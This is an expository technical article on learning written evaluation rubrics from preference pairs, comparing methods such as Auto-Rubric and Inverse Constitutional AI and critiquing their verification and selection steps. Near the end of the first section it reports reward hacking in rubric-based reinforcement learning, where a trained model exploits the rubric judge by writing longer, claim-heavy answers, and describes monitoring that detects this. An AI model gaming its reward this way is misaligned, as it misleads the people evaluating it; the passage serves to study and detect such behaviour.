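# Do Rubrics Learned from Preference Data Work on New Prompts? Fidelity and Applicability

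## What a learned rubric set is, and what it means for it to transfer

A learned rubric set is a short list of written standards for judging AI systems' answers, which a language model has inferred from examples. In each example, a person (or sometimes another AI model) read two answers to the same request and marked the better one. A language model then uses the list to compare answers to requests that were not in those examples. The list transfers if these new comparisons are correct.

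### From recorded choices to written criteria

Rubrics are learned from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one the annotator preferred. Developers use such pairs to train language models and to rank finished ones. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a public website that builds its leaderboard from visitors' votes between two models' answers. The label doesn't include the reason for the annotator's choice, which may have been the response's accuracy, its politeness, or just its use of bullet points.

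The usual way to learn from preference pairs is to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and the rejected response. The standard formula, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability of the recorded choice at

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

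where $\sigma$ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. The result will score any response to any prompt, but nobody can read off why one response scored higher than another.

Rubrics offer a readable alternative. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark work against stated criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Here, a criterion is one written standard, such as "follows the requested format", and a rubric set is the whole list. Some papers call a criterion a principle and the whole list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model gives feedback based on written principles.

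Applying a rubric set requires a judge, a language model that reads the rubric set, the prompt and the responses and gives a verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes judges that pick the better of two responses, rate one response on a numeric scale, or answer yes or no to each criterion in turn. With preference pairs, the final verdict has to be a winner, whichever method the judge uses. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) argue in *PReMISE* that the judge and the rubric set form one instrument, so the same model with two different rubrics is two different evaluators. They also point out that a flaw in a reusable rubric set affects every prompt the set is applied to.

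Developers want written criteria mainly because they can read and edit them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model write candidate principles for preference data, then counted how often each one agreed with the annotators. On the AlpacaEval dataset, the principle "provides a numbered list format" applied to only 12.2% of pairs, but it matched the human choice in 73.4% of those. A developer who finds this principle in a rubric set can delete it. A reward model may have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, and removing it would require more data and training.

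Learning written criteria also takes few examples. Findeis and colleagues learned their AlpacaEval lists from 65 preference pairs at a time. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), by researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group, stopped after 70 pairs, about 1.5% of the 4,626 available.

Findeis and colleagues call their compressed lists lossy and concede that a reward model may be the better choice when accuracy matters most. Learning from real choices also doesn't guarantee good criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria induced from chosen and rejected responses can inherit artefacts of those labels, and the numbered list may be one.

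### What the learning maximises, and what the user wants

Suppose there are $N$ training pairs. In words, the objective is to choose the rubric set under which the judge gets as many of them right as possible. *Auto-Rubric* writes it as

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{eval}_R(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-) = \text{correct}\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{eval}_R$ is the judge's verdict when given the list $R$, and the bracket is 1 when that verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Nobody can search all possible lists of English sentences, so in practice a language model proposes criteria for one pair at a time and a later step condenses them.

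The formula doesn't refer to new prompts. A list could score perfectly by including one entry per training pair, each describing the prompt in detail and naming the features of the winning response, yet be no help on a new prompt. Findeis and colleagues guard against this by maximising the same kind of agreement while limiting the list to $n$ principles. This limit forces each criterion to cover several pairs, but it doesn't ensure that the criteria are right outside the training data.

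The user wants something else. If $Q$ stands for the comparisons the judge will meet in use, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_Q(R) = \Pr_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{eval}_R(x,y^+,y^-) = \text{correct}\big].$$

Nobody can compute this directly either, but held-out accuracy estimates it. Held-out accuracy is the judge's agreement with the labels on pairs that were not used to write or select the criteria. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy. The estimate applies only to the population the held-out pairs came from. If the prompts, responses or annotators in use differ from those in training, there is a distribution shift, and held-out pairs from the old source no longer give a reliable estimate of the judge's accuracy in use.

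Two properties of a rubric set correspond to these two quantities. Fidelity is how well verdicts under the list reproduce the preferences it came from. Applicability is how far the list gives relevant and correct verdicts on prompts outside the training data. "Relevant" and "correct" can come apart, and each has its own measure for a single criterion. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the criterion favours one response instead of returning a tie or "not applicable"; precision is the share of those covered pairs on which it favours the preferred response. For the numbered-list principle the two figures were 12.2% and 73.4%. (Some papers say "accuracy" for precision, and Roy and colleagues use "applicability" more narrowly, for the average share of a list's criteria that come into play on a prompt.)

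A small generalisation gap does not by itself show that a rubric set is useful. An empty rubric list has almost no gap, because the judge relies on its built-in preferences in both training and testing.

### A condolence message and a tax rule

An invented example shows how little a single choice settles. A user asks for a message to a colleague whose father has died. One response is 45 words long, plain and warm. The other runs to 200 words, with a paragraph on the stages of grief and some advice about sleep. The annotator prefers the short one. A language model asked to explain the choice could propose any of these:

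- "Is under 80 words."
- "Fits its length and tone to the occasion."
- "Is appropriate."

A judge using any one of these rubrics would pick the short message, so they all have perfect fidelity on this pair. Even a thousand more condolence messages might not reveal a difference between them.

Now a different user asks when a self-employed person may deduct the cost of a home office. One response says in 60 words that a deduction often exists and that an accountant will know. The other uses 300 words to set out the conditions and work through an example. Most people asking this would want the longer one.

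The 80-word limit applies to the new prompt but favors the short answer, which is the wrong verdict and worse than giving none. If the model had written "condolence messages should be under 80 words", the criterion would have returned "not applicable" here and had no effect. "Fits its length and tone to the occasion" directs the judge to consider what the occasion calls for. Here that is conditions and an example, so the long answer wins. The judge still has to know something about what a tax question requires to apply this criterion.

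The phrase "is appropriate" leaves everything to the judge. A strong judge will probably choose the long answer, so the criterion will seem to have transferred even though the verdict would have been the same without it. With a weaker judge, the vagueness leads to errors. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using it may reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

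Judges usually pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't determine one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) had a model assess responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then compare them overall. In 31 of the comparisons, the model judged each response better on some quality and worse on another. It had no rule for weighing the qualities, but it still named a winner in 30 of the 31. The sample is small, but it shows how a rubric can appear to determine a result that the judge actually decided.

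More varied training data would help with the word limit. Roy and colleagues note that length or brevity may separate many pairs but agree with the annotators only about half the time, and they drop criteria like this. That works only if the data contain prompts on which short answers lose. Without such prompts, several rubric sets can explain the same preferences equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this problem by its statistical name, the Rashomon effect. Because these sets have equal fidelity, choosing among them requires more varied data or a built-in bias towards one kind of criterion.

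### The Auto-Rubric claim

*Auto-Rubric* (October 2025, later revised and retitled) claims to achieve both fidelity and applicability in two steps. The first, induction, is meant to provide fidelity. A model writes criteria for one preference pair, a judge applies them to that pair, and the model revises them until the verdict matches the label. To make the criteria applicable to new prompts, the second step, compression, selects a small, varied subset from the pool, and a model arranges it under a few headings that mention no particular prompt.

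The argument depends on the paper's stated key assumption that the criteria behind human preferences "exhibit significant generalization ability across diverse queries". The reasoning is that people generally prefer logical, well-organised and factual responses, whatever they asked about. If this is true, a few dozen preference pairs are enough to find the criteria, and listing them without the prompts loses little information.

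The lists give the assumption some support. The researchers learned one from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, and the other from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. Each list has five headings, and four of them roughly match: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, and thorough coverage. The fifth is fidelity to narrative and context in one list and ethical responsibility in the other. But the same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote both lists, so some of the resemblance may come from general criteria for a good answer that it would have produced from almost any data.

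The method checks criteria against the labels only during induction, one pair at a time. It then selects criteria that differ in meaning from one another, without checking the labels again. The list as a whole may therefore not be faithful even if each criterion is, and "is appropriate" could pass the first check as easily as the better criterion. The paper acknowledges that its general headings may not be enough everywhere and suggests that nuanced safety questions may need their own criteria.

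### Five meanings of "unseen"

Whether a rubric set works on unseen cases depends on what was missing from its training, and researchers use the word "transfer" for at least five situations.

The mildest form of transfer is to new prompts of the same kind. Findeis and colleagues split AlpacaEval at random, learned from one part and tested on another. Roy and colleagues did the same on a larger scale, using 1,000 pairs to find the criteria and a separate 3,000 to test them. A random split keeps the mix of topics, the annotators and the models behind the responses about the same. A list learned from condolence messages is tested on more condolence messages, so the 80-word limit still applies.

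Transfer to a new domain, as in the tax question, is harder. *Auto-Rubric* applies criteria from general conversation to mathematics and code, where "strict compliance with requirements" has to mean something like checking what type of value a function returns.

New annotators may disagree with the old ones about the same responses. Findeis and colleagues wrote separate lists for two Chatbot Arena users with differing tastes, from 9 and 12 labelled pairs, and neither list worked well for the other user. Better wording would not fix this, because a list faithful to one person should fail on someone who wants the opposite. A partial solution is to transfer the procedure and write a new list for each user. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) trains a rubric generator on Amazon reviews, then uses it to write criteria for new users in a product category outside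 its training data. The generator still needs each user's past reviews as input.

Transfer can mean applying a rubric set with a new judge to the same data. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) freezes a bank of criteria learned with one judge and tests it with four others, all of which did better with the criteria than without them. A criterion that depends heavily on the judge's interpretation, such as "is appropriate", can change meaning with a new judge even if its wording stays the same.

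Finally, the responses may come from a model trained against the rubric. Even when the prompts are familiar, these responses are new, because training has pushed them towards whatever the list rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trained model that beats its own starting point under the rubric but loses to it when judges of the same class compare the responses without one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the rubric-based judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Most of the rubric's weight lay on criteria that check whether a response contains something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. Some of these criteria were far more specific than those in a short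 learned list (one asks for a particular fact about blood plasma in pregnancy), so the percentages may not carry over to learned lists, but the mechanism should. For example, a model trained on the criterion "is under 80 words" would learn to keep every answer under 80 words, even when a prompt needs a longer one.

This kind of failure develops during training, so a single test beforehand can miss it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps on prompts from outside the training distribution, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and checks whether the two scores diverge. A constant bias in either judge shifts its scores by a fixed amount, so it doesn't cause divergence. Because the stronger judge also grades against the criteria, the check is better suited to detecting when the model exploits the training judge's errors than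 to detecting missing criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) updates the list itself during training, drawing new criteria from new comparisons.

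## Writing criteria from single comparisons

A language model can find a reason for almost any choice between two responses, so methods that learn rubrics from preference pairs test their criteria. They give the criteria to a judge and see whether it picks the same response as the annotator. This test makes the criteria faithful to their own pair, but it is much less clear whether the test improves them on other prompts.

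### How the loop works

*Auto-Rubric* handles each pair separately and uses one model, Qwen3-32B, in every role. The model first sees the prompt, both responses and the label, and writes a few criteria that should rank the responses correctly. It then acts as the judge. This time it sees the prompt, the responses and the new criteria, but no label, and ranks the two responses. If the ranking matches the label, the criteria go into a pool. If it doesn't, the model gets its failed criteria back with an account of what went wrong and writes new ones. Write $R_i^{(t)}$ for the criteria for pair $i$ after $t$ revisions. Then

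$$R_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{revise}\big(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-, R_i^{(t)}\big) \quad \text{whenever the verdict under } R_i^{(t)} \text{ is wrong,}$$

and the loop ends at the first correct verdict or after ten revisions.

In the condolence example, the annotator preferred the short message to the long one with advice about sleep. Suppose the model first writes "offers practical help". The judge picks the long message, so the check fails. Given this result, the model writes "is under 80 words", and the judge picks the short message. "Fits its length and tone to the occasion" would also have passed, but the loop stops at the first list that passes, even if a better one exists.

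The prompts that run the loop make the check weaker than it sounds. The judge is not allowed to call a tie, so it must pick a winner even when a criterion has no bearing on the pair. It also applies all the criteria for a pair together, so several useless criteria can enter the pool alongside one good one. The prompts for writing and revising criteria focus on getting this one ranking right and include no instruction to produce criteria that would work elsewhere.

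### Accuracy on the pairs themselves

On HelpSteer3, which has human labels, the judge using the first criteria picked the same response as the annotator on 86.1% of pairs. Agreement rose to 92.7% in the first two or three iterations and finished at 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, it rose from 93.9% to 97.4% and then to 99.2%. Agreement on both datasets was nearly flat from about the sixth iteration. *Auto-Rubric* attributes the difference between the datasets to GPT-4's scores following more uniform patterns than human choices do. It may also be easier for one language model to reproduce another's preferences.

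All of these figures measure fidelity to the pairs used to write the criteria. The model was given the correct answer before it wrote anything, the judge tested the criteria on the same two responses, and the model replaced any that failed. "Is under 80 words" counts as a success here, regardless of how it performs on the tax question. The 95.8% is an average over many separate lists, because each pair has its own criteria at this stage. Most of those criteria won't remain after compression, so the figure isn't the training accuracy of the final rubric set.

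For comparison, *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model as a judge on HelpSteer3. The judge agreed with the annotators on 70.3% of pairs without criteria, and on 71.4% with criteria that a second model had written without knowing the label. The gap between 71.4% and 86.1% is only suggestive, because the judge is different and the selection of pairs may be too. But we would expect a gap in this direction if criteria written by a model that knows the label include information about it.

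### Passing by luck

Repeated attempts raise the success rate even if the criteria are worthless. Suppose the criteria have no content at all and the judge flips a fair coin each time it reads them. Half the pairs pass at the first attempt, half of the remainder at the second, and so on. If $p$ is the chance of passing at one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing within $k$ attempts is

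$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1/2$ and $k = 4$ this is 15/16, or about 94%. With ten attempts it is 1,023 in 1,024.

Writing several candidates at once has a similar effect. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to judging AI-generated images. The model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair and checks each one separately. If the judge picked at random from each pair, at least one of the five would pass on the first attempt 31 times out of 32. The paper discards candidates that still fail after the last revision, and it fairly describes the check as a "weak safeguard" against a model reinforcing its own errors.

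Real judges do better than a coin flip, which makes it easier for empty criteria to pass. With a judge that agrees with the annotators on 75% of pairs without any help, empty criteria would pass 75% of the time on the first attempt and, if attempts were independent, 15 times in 16 by the second. But attempts are correlated, because the same model reading the same two responses tends to repeat its verdict. If it always did, empty criteria would still pass 75% of the time, however many attempts it made.

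On HelpSteer3, the results of repeated attempts at the same pair do look correlated. At the first attempt, 13.9% of pairs failed. If each revision had been a coin flip, one revision would have raised the overall pass rate to about 93%, and almost no failures would have remained after nine. The actual loop took two or three iterations to reach 92.7%, and 4.2% of pairs were still failing at the end. Revision therefore worked more slowly than coin flips would have, apparently because Qwen3-32B picks the "wrong" response on these pairs quite consistently. This counts against luck as the main explanation for the later passes. It doesn't show that the revised criteria are good, because a criterion could also change the verdict by naming any feature that only the preferred response has.

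Measuring what the criteria contribute requires the judge's accuracy on the same pairs without criteria, ideally with the same number of attempts. The first set of criteria would be adding about one point if Qwen3-32B already picked the annotator's choice on 85% of these pairs, but about sixteen if it did so on 70%. *Auto-Rubric* reports scores without criteria for the public benchmarks it uses but not for the training pairs, so the convergence curves don't show how much the criteria contribute.

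### When the label is wrong

Annotators sometimes choose the worse response by accident or because they missed an error. Suppose the person comparing the two answers about home-office tax clicked on the vague 60-word one by mistake. A sensible criterion like "explains the conditions for the deduction" favours the other answer, so it fails the check. The revision prompt then has the model work out why its criteria didn't give the correct ranking, with no option to reject the label. After a few attempts the model might arrive at "refers the user to a professional", which passes and enters the pool in the same way as criteria from correctly labelled pairs.

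The loop turned 9.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs from failures into passes, about 70% of those that failed at first. On UltraFeedback, it did so for 5.3% of pairs, or 87% of the initial failures. Wrong labels probably cluster among these pairs, because the judge at first preferred the other response even after reading criteria written to justify the label. But the group should also include pairs where the annotator noticed something real that the model had missed, and these may be the most useful pairs in the dataset. Accuracy rises in both cases, so one would have to read the criteria or try them on other pairs to tell the two apart.

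### What the check adds on other data

The best evidence that the loop helps with transfer comes from an experiment that removed parts of the loop. Criteria were learned from HelpSteer3, and Qwen3-32B then used the finished rubric sets to judge responses on two public benchmarks, RewardBench2 and RM-Bench. Both contain prompts with better and worse responses, and RM-Bench focuses on subtle errors and on whether an attractive style can mislead the judge. In the "revised without checking" version, the model rewrites its criteria without checking whether they gave the right verdict.

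| How the model wrote the criteria | RewardBench2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Written once | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Revised without checking | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Full loop | 82.27 | 88.11 |

The full loop scores 2.43 points higher than a single pass on RewardBench2 and 2.04 points higher on RM-Bench. Comparing the full loop with revision alone isolates the effect of the check, which adds only 0.29 points on RewardBench2. That difference could easily be noise, since *Auto-Rubric* reports a standard deviation of 0.35 on this benchmark across five runs of the complete procedure with different random seeds. Nearly all of the improvement over a single pass came from having the model rewrite its criteria, which it could do without consulting the label again.

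The result was the opposite on RM-Bench, where revision alone was slightly worse than a single pass and the check added 2.32 points. That gain is about ten times the standard deviation between runs (0.22), but this figure is for the full loop only, and the unchecked versions may vary more. One possible reason for the result is that rewriting makes criteria sound better without making them more decisive, and that this matters more on a benchmark built around subtle errors. The experiment doesn't test this guess.

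The paper concludes that a model can induce reliable criteria only by verifying them against the label. The RM-Bench results support this, but the RewardBench2 results hardly do. On RewardBench2, using criteria that the model wrote once without verification gains 4.29 points over using no criteria, compared with 6.72 points for the full method.

### Discarding failures instead of revising them

Liu, Xu and colleagues also check criteria against the label, but they discard those that fail instead of rewriting them. In the first step, which they call contrastive rubric generation, a model sees the preferred and rejected responses together. It copies the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a limit of two paragraphs, as "hard rules". Next it notes what made the preferred response better. These notes may be specific to the topic, such as that the response correctly called Zeus a myth. The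 model must then turn each note into a principle that would apply in any domain. Under the instructions, a principle is invalid if it still mentions a particular fact, name or event. This requirement somewhat encourages applicability while the criteria are being written, whereas *Auto-Rubric* leaves generalising to its later compression step.

Next, a judge reads the rubric and compares the responses it was written from, and a filter keeps the rubric if at least half of the verdicts match the labels. Two responses give only one verdict, so it must be correct. Empty criteria judged by a coin flip would pass half the time, compared with 15 times in 16 after four attempts in a loop. A ranked list of four responses gives six pairs, and three correct verdicts are enough to pass, which coin flips would produce 42 times in 64. The filter also drops every pair that the judge got wrong, so agreement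 in the finished dataset is perfect by construction and doesn't measure how good the rubrics are.

A false reason for a wrong label has only one chance to pass the filter here, which is an advantage over the loop. But the filter also removes correctly labelled pairs on which people disagree with the judge, so the remaining pairs will lean towards preferences that the judge can already reproduce. The size of this bias depends partly on whether the same model writes the criteria and judges with them, since two different models are less likely to share blind spots. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a single model that writes and checks, but their settings list GPT-4.1-Mini for writing and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for judging.

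Since the judge applies each rubric as a whole, useless criteria can get through this filter too. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the rubrics they examined from existing datasets had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%.

Their own method tries to avoid the surplus by diagnosing the responses before writing any rules. A model first examines each response on the relevant quality dimensions, such as factual accuracy, format or completeness. For every finding, it must quote evidence from the response and point to the part of the prompt that makes the finding matter. The second step uses both diagnoses to write the fewest rules that distinguish the two responses. A judge then compares the pair again under these rules, and the method keeps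 the rules only if the verdict matches the label.

One of the paper's cases shows the benefit of the diagnoses. A user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language, and the longer of two answers breaks off mid-sentence. Rules written in one step, without the diagnoses, required the answer to mention Node.js and JavaScript's dual use. Both answers did, and the judge chose the longer, incomplete one. The rules based on the diagnoses required a complete answer, and the judge chose correctly.

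The average gains are also large. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy over three benchmarks was 76.4% without rubrics, 79.0% with one-step rubrics and 85.8% with the contrast step. On RM-Bench, the contrast step added 11.1 points. But these scores don't show that a criterion from one pair works on another. A trained rubric generator wrote new criteria for every test pair after reading both responses, so the scores show that the skill of writing criteria transferred. Some of the criteria couldn't have transferred anyway. One rule for a geometry problem about touching circles required the answer to arrive at $r = 1+\sqrt{2}$, which is correct for that problem but useless for almost any other prompt.

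The instructions for the synthesis step are meant to prevent such rules. They forbid details specific to one answer unless the prompt requires them, and they tell the model not to assume from any label which response is better. But the output template in the same instructions has an "expected_winner" field already filled in with "A". If that field holds the real label when the model writes its rules, the label may still influence them.

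### Testing a criterion on someone else's pair

During the writing stage, none of these methods tests a criterion on a prompt other than the one it came from. *Auto-Rubric* and *CDRRM* test it on the same pair they used to write it. *OpenRubrics* can test a rubric on several pairs when it has a ranked list, but all the responses answer the same prompt and were in the model's input when it wrote the rubric. For UltraFeedback, *OpenRubrics* keeps only the best and worst responses to each prompt, which leaves a single, usually easy pair.

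With 70 pairs, testing each pair's criteria on the other 69 would take only 4,830 judgments. "Is under 80 words" would predict preferences well for condolence messages and badly for tax questions, and a criterion invented to justify a wrong label would probably do little better than chance. The judge would need the option to answer "not applicable", or it would fall back on its own preferences when a criterion didn't apply.

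*MetaRubric* (2026), which revises rubrics for use in training, includes a step of this kind. Its instructions call for a panel of judges to assess a response to a held-out case before seeing the proposed revision, without access to the training reward or the revision's validation score. The revision is then checked against this assessment, which nobody could have adjusted to suit it. Findeis and colleagues also test their candidate principles on other preference pairs, but only after writing them, to choose which to keep.

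## Reducing many criteria to a short list

A pool of criteria written for separate preference pairs is too long and repetitive to give to a judge. Many entries reword "be clear", and others fit only the prompt they came from. *Auto-Rubric* shortens the pool by keeping criteria that differ in meaning, though these may still be wrong. Findeis and colleagues keep criteria whose verdicts match the annotators' choices on the training pairs, though some of that agreement may be due to chance.

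### Choosing criteria that differ in meaning

*Auto-Rubric* starts by converting each criterion into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Criteria with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If the columns of a matrix $E$ are the vectors for a list $R$ of $|R|$ criteria, the list's score is its coding rate,

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{E^{\top}E}{\varepsilon^{2}|R|}\right).$$

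The entries of $E^{\top}E$ compare every pair of criteria. If the vectors have length 1, an entry is 1 when two criteria have the same meaning and 0 when their meanings are unrelated. The determinant combines these entries into something like a volume, which is large when the vectors point in many different directions.

The measure comes from data compression. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020) used it to train neural networks to separate different classes of images. The paper describes the coding rate as the average number of bits needed to store each vector with an error below $\varepsilon$. Similar vectors take fewer bits to store together, so a high rate means that a list contains little repetition.

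Nobody knows a fast way to find the best list of a given size, so *Auto-Rubric* builds one greedily. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises $C$ the most. Preference pairs arrive in batches of ten. After each batch, the method pools the new criteria with the ones already selected and selects again. It stops when the gain in $C$ stays below 0.002 for two iterations in a row.

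The score favours criteria that differ from one another, as a small example shows. With vectors of length 1, natural logarithms and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the paper's setting, a list with one criterion scores $\frac{1}{2}\ln 5$, or 0.805, whatever the criterion is, so the first choice is arbitrary. Two unrelated criteria, say "gets the facts right" and "fits its length and tone to the occasion", score $\ln 3$, or 1.099. Adding a third criterion that only rewords the second, with an identical vector, lowers the score to about 1.073, because the formula divides by the number of criteria and the repetition adds no new direction. An unrelated third criterion would have raised it to 1.271.

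Partial overlap works the same way. If the list contains only "gets the facts right", adding a near-paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 brings the score to 0.875. Adding an almost unrelated criterion, such as "mentions a vegetable", with a similarity of 0.1 brings it to 1.096. The greedy step would therefore choose the unrelated criterion, even if the paraphrase were a better wording of the rule about facts.

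### What the score leaves out

The formula doesn't use preference labels. Labels affect the list only through the candidate pool, because each criterion came from a group that had to yield the right verdict on its own pair. That test is easy to pass, as the fair-coin calculation for repeated attempts showed. A false explanation for a mistaken click, such as "refers the user to a professional", might have an advantage in selection, because false explanations are likely to be odder than true ones and odd criteria score well.

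The score also gives no credit for repetition across pairs, although *Auto-Rubric* describes the aim of this stage as keeping the "most essential and recurrent" criteria. Suppose factual accuracy explains the choice in 30 of the 70 pairs, and a preference for rhyme explains it in one. After the method has picked one criterion about accuracy, the other 29 add almost nothing to $C$, while the criterion about rhyme adds a lot, so accuracy and rhyme each get one place on the list. The fact that 30 separate pairs led to the same criterion is some evidence that it will matter on new prompts, but the selection doesn't use that evidence.

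The greedy step may also mishandle opposite criteria. Embedding models often give "is under 80 words" and "is over 80 words" similar vectors because both are about word counts. The greedy step would then tend to keep one and skip the other, regardless of which one annotators agree with.

Selecting by variety can still be worthwhile. A judge that reads five versions of "be clear" may give clarity too much weight, and a longer list leaves less room for anything else. The method also takes little compute, since it needs only an embedding for each criterion and no further verdicts from a judge.

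In *Auto-Rubric*'s test, a randomly selected list scored 79.11% on RewardBench2 and 86.80% on RM-Bench, while the list with the highest coding rate scored 82.27% and 88.11%. These gains of 3.16 and 1.31 points are several times the variation between runs of the full method, although different random lists may vary more. On each benchmark, random selection achieves about half of the full method's improvement over using no criteria. The test compares selecting for variety only with random selection, so it shows that variety is better than chance but not that it is better than checking the labels.

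### Does the early stop show that human criteria are few?

*Auto-Rubric* stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs. The paper takes this as confirmation that a very small share of the data was enough to capture the core criteria behind people's preferences. If people judged answers by hundreds of unrelated standards, the argument goes, each new batch would have kept adding some to the list. The gains stopped, so there can't be many left to find.

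The printed formula makes the gains dry up anyway. The paper doesn't include the calculation, but it is short. Since $\ln(1+\lambda)$ never exceeds $\lambda$, the coding rate of any list of unit vectors is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\frac{E^{\top}E}{\varepsilon^{2}|R|}\right) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^{2}} = 2.$$

For $n$ criteria with completely unrelated meanings, the score is

$$C_n = \frac{n}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{4}{n}\right) \approx 2 - \frac{4}{n},$$

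so one more unrelated criterion adds only about $4/n^2$. Ten such criteria already reach 84% of the maximum. The 43rd adds less than 0.002, so the stopping rule would end the search there or just after, even if thousands of equally new criteria were waiting. If every two criteria had a similarity of 0.5, which is probably more realistic, the gain would drop below the threshold at the 29th.

The paper does not make entirely clear whether the threshold applies to each added criterion or to a whole batch. If it applies to batches, and each batch adds ten unrelated criteria, the gain falls below 0.002 once the list has about 134 entries. The search would take longer, but the formula would still determine the limit.

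The original coding rate behaves quite differently. In the version by Yu and colleagues, the fraction inside the determinant also contains the number of dimensions $d$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{m\varepsilon^{2}}ZZ^{\top}\right),$$

where $Z$ holds the vectors and $m$ is how many there are. Swapping $ZZ^{\top}$ for $E^{\top}E$ makes no difference to the determinant, but dropping $d$ makes a large one. Embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This is how the two versions grow for unrelated criteria, taking $d = 1{,}000$ as an example:

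| Number of unrelated criteria | Score as printed | Score with the factor $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 7.60 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 29.97 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 53.03 |
| 40 | 1.91 | 92.30 |

With the factor, the 43rd unrelated criterion would add about 1.78, almost 900 times the threshold. Gains would become tiny only when new criteria nearly repeated the existing ones, so an early stop would indicate that the remaining criteria were nearly redundant.

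So the value of the paper's evidence depends on which version the researchers ran. ModelScope, the project that publishes the code, calls the selection step MCR² in its documentation, which is the abbreviation Yu and colleagues use for their method. That may mean the software includes $d$, but the name is at best a loose description, because their full method subtracts the coding rates of separate classes from the rate of the whole set and *Auto-Rubric*'s formula does not. The printed formula also predicts an early stop, whereas with $d$ included, seventy varied prompts would probably keep producing criteria that are at least slightly new. The calculation as printed therefore doesn't support the claim, though it could if the code includes $d$.

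Even with the factor, saturation would describe the pool of criteria and not directly the annotators' reasons. One model wrote all the criteria, and it may use the same few stock phrases for very different reasons. For example, an annotator might prefer a short condolence message because the long one felt cold, but the model might write "is clear and concise", the same phrase it used for the previous ten pairs. The embeddings would then show repetition even though the annotators' reasons varied.

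### Choosing criteria that match the labels

Findeis and colleagues bring the labels back in at this stage. Their algorithm for Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads one preference pair at a time and proposes principles that might explain the choice. By default it uses two different prompts and writes several principles for each, so that the pool contains a range of rules.
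2. **Cluster.** An embedding model converts the principles into vectors, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** The method picks one principle at random from each group and discards the rest.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to the training pairs. For every pair, the principle can favour the first response, favour the second or be "not relevant".
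5. **Filter.** The method drops principles that hurt agreement with the annotators and those that were relevant on less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by their number of correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

*Auto-Rubric* has no equivalent of the fourth step, which tests each principle on pairs it didn't come from and allows "not relevant" as an answer. If the data included enough tax questions, "is under 80 words" would get more incorrect votes than correct ones, and the filter would remove it.

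The 10% floor is meant to exclude principles too specific to generalise. With 65 training pairs, it requires a principle to be relevant on at least seven. The ranking also favours broad principles. Suppose one principle is relevant on 60 pairs and gets 35 right and 25 wrong, for a net score of 10. Another is relevant on eight pairs and gets them all right, for a net score of 8. The first ranks higher, but whether it is the better choice depends on the verdicts the rest of the list gives on the 25 pairs it gets wrong. A ranking of individual principles can't take that into account.

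Some good principles are never tested, because the third step randomly picks one from each group before the method looks at any votes. If "fits its length and tone to the occasion" and "is appropriate" land in the same group, the choice between them is random. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn against using too few groups. Using more groups lets duplicates through, so they offer an optional last step that clusters the best-scoring principles again and keeps the top one from each cluster. Selecting for agreement first and variety second seems a sensible way to get both.

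Testing costs more than comparing embeddings. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a follow-up to ICAI, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) estimate that each run takes about 100 model calls to write principles and 10,000 to collect the votes. At the average prices and call lengths they give, 10,000 calls would cost only about seven dollars. To save calls, Findeis and colleagues have the model vote on several principles at once, though one answer may then influence the next. They expect this effect to be small when the model is only comparing two responses.

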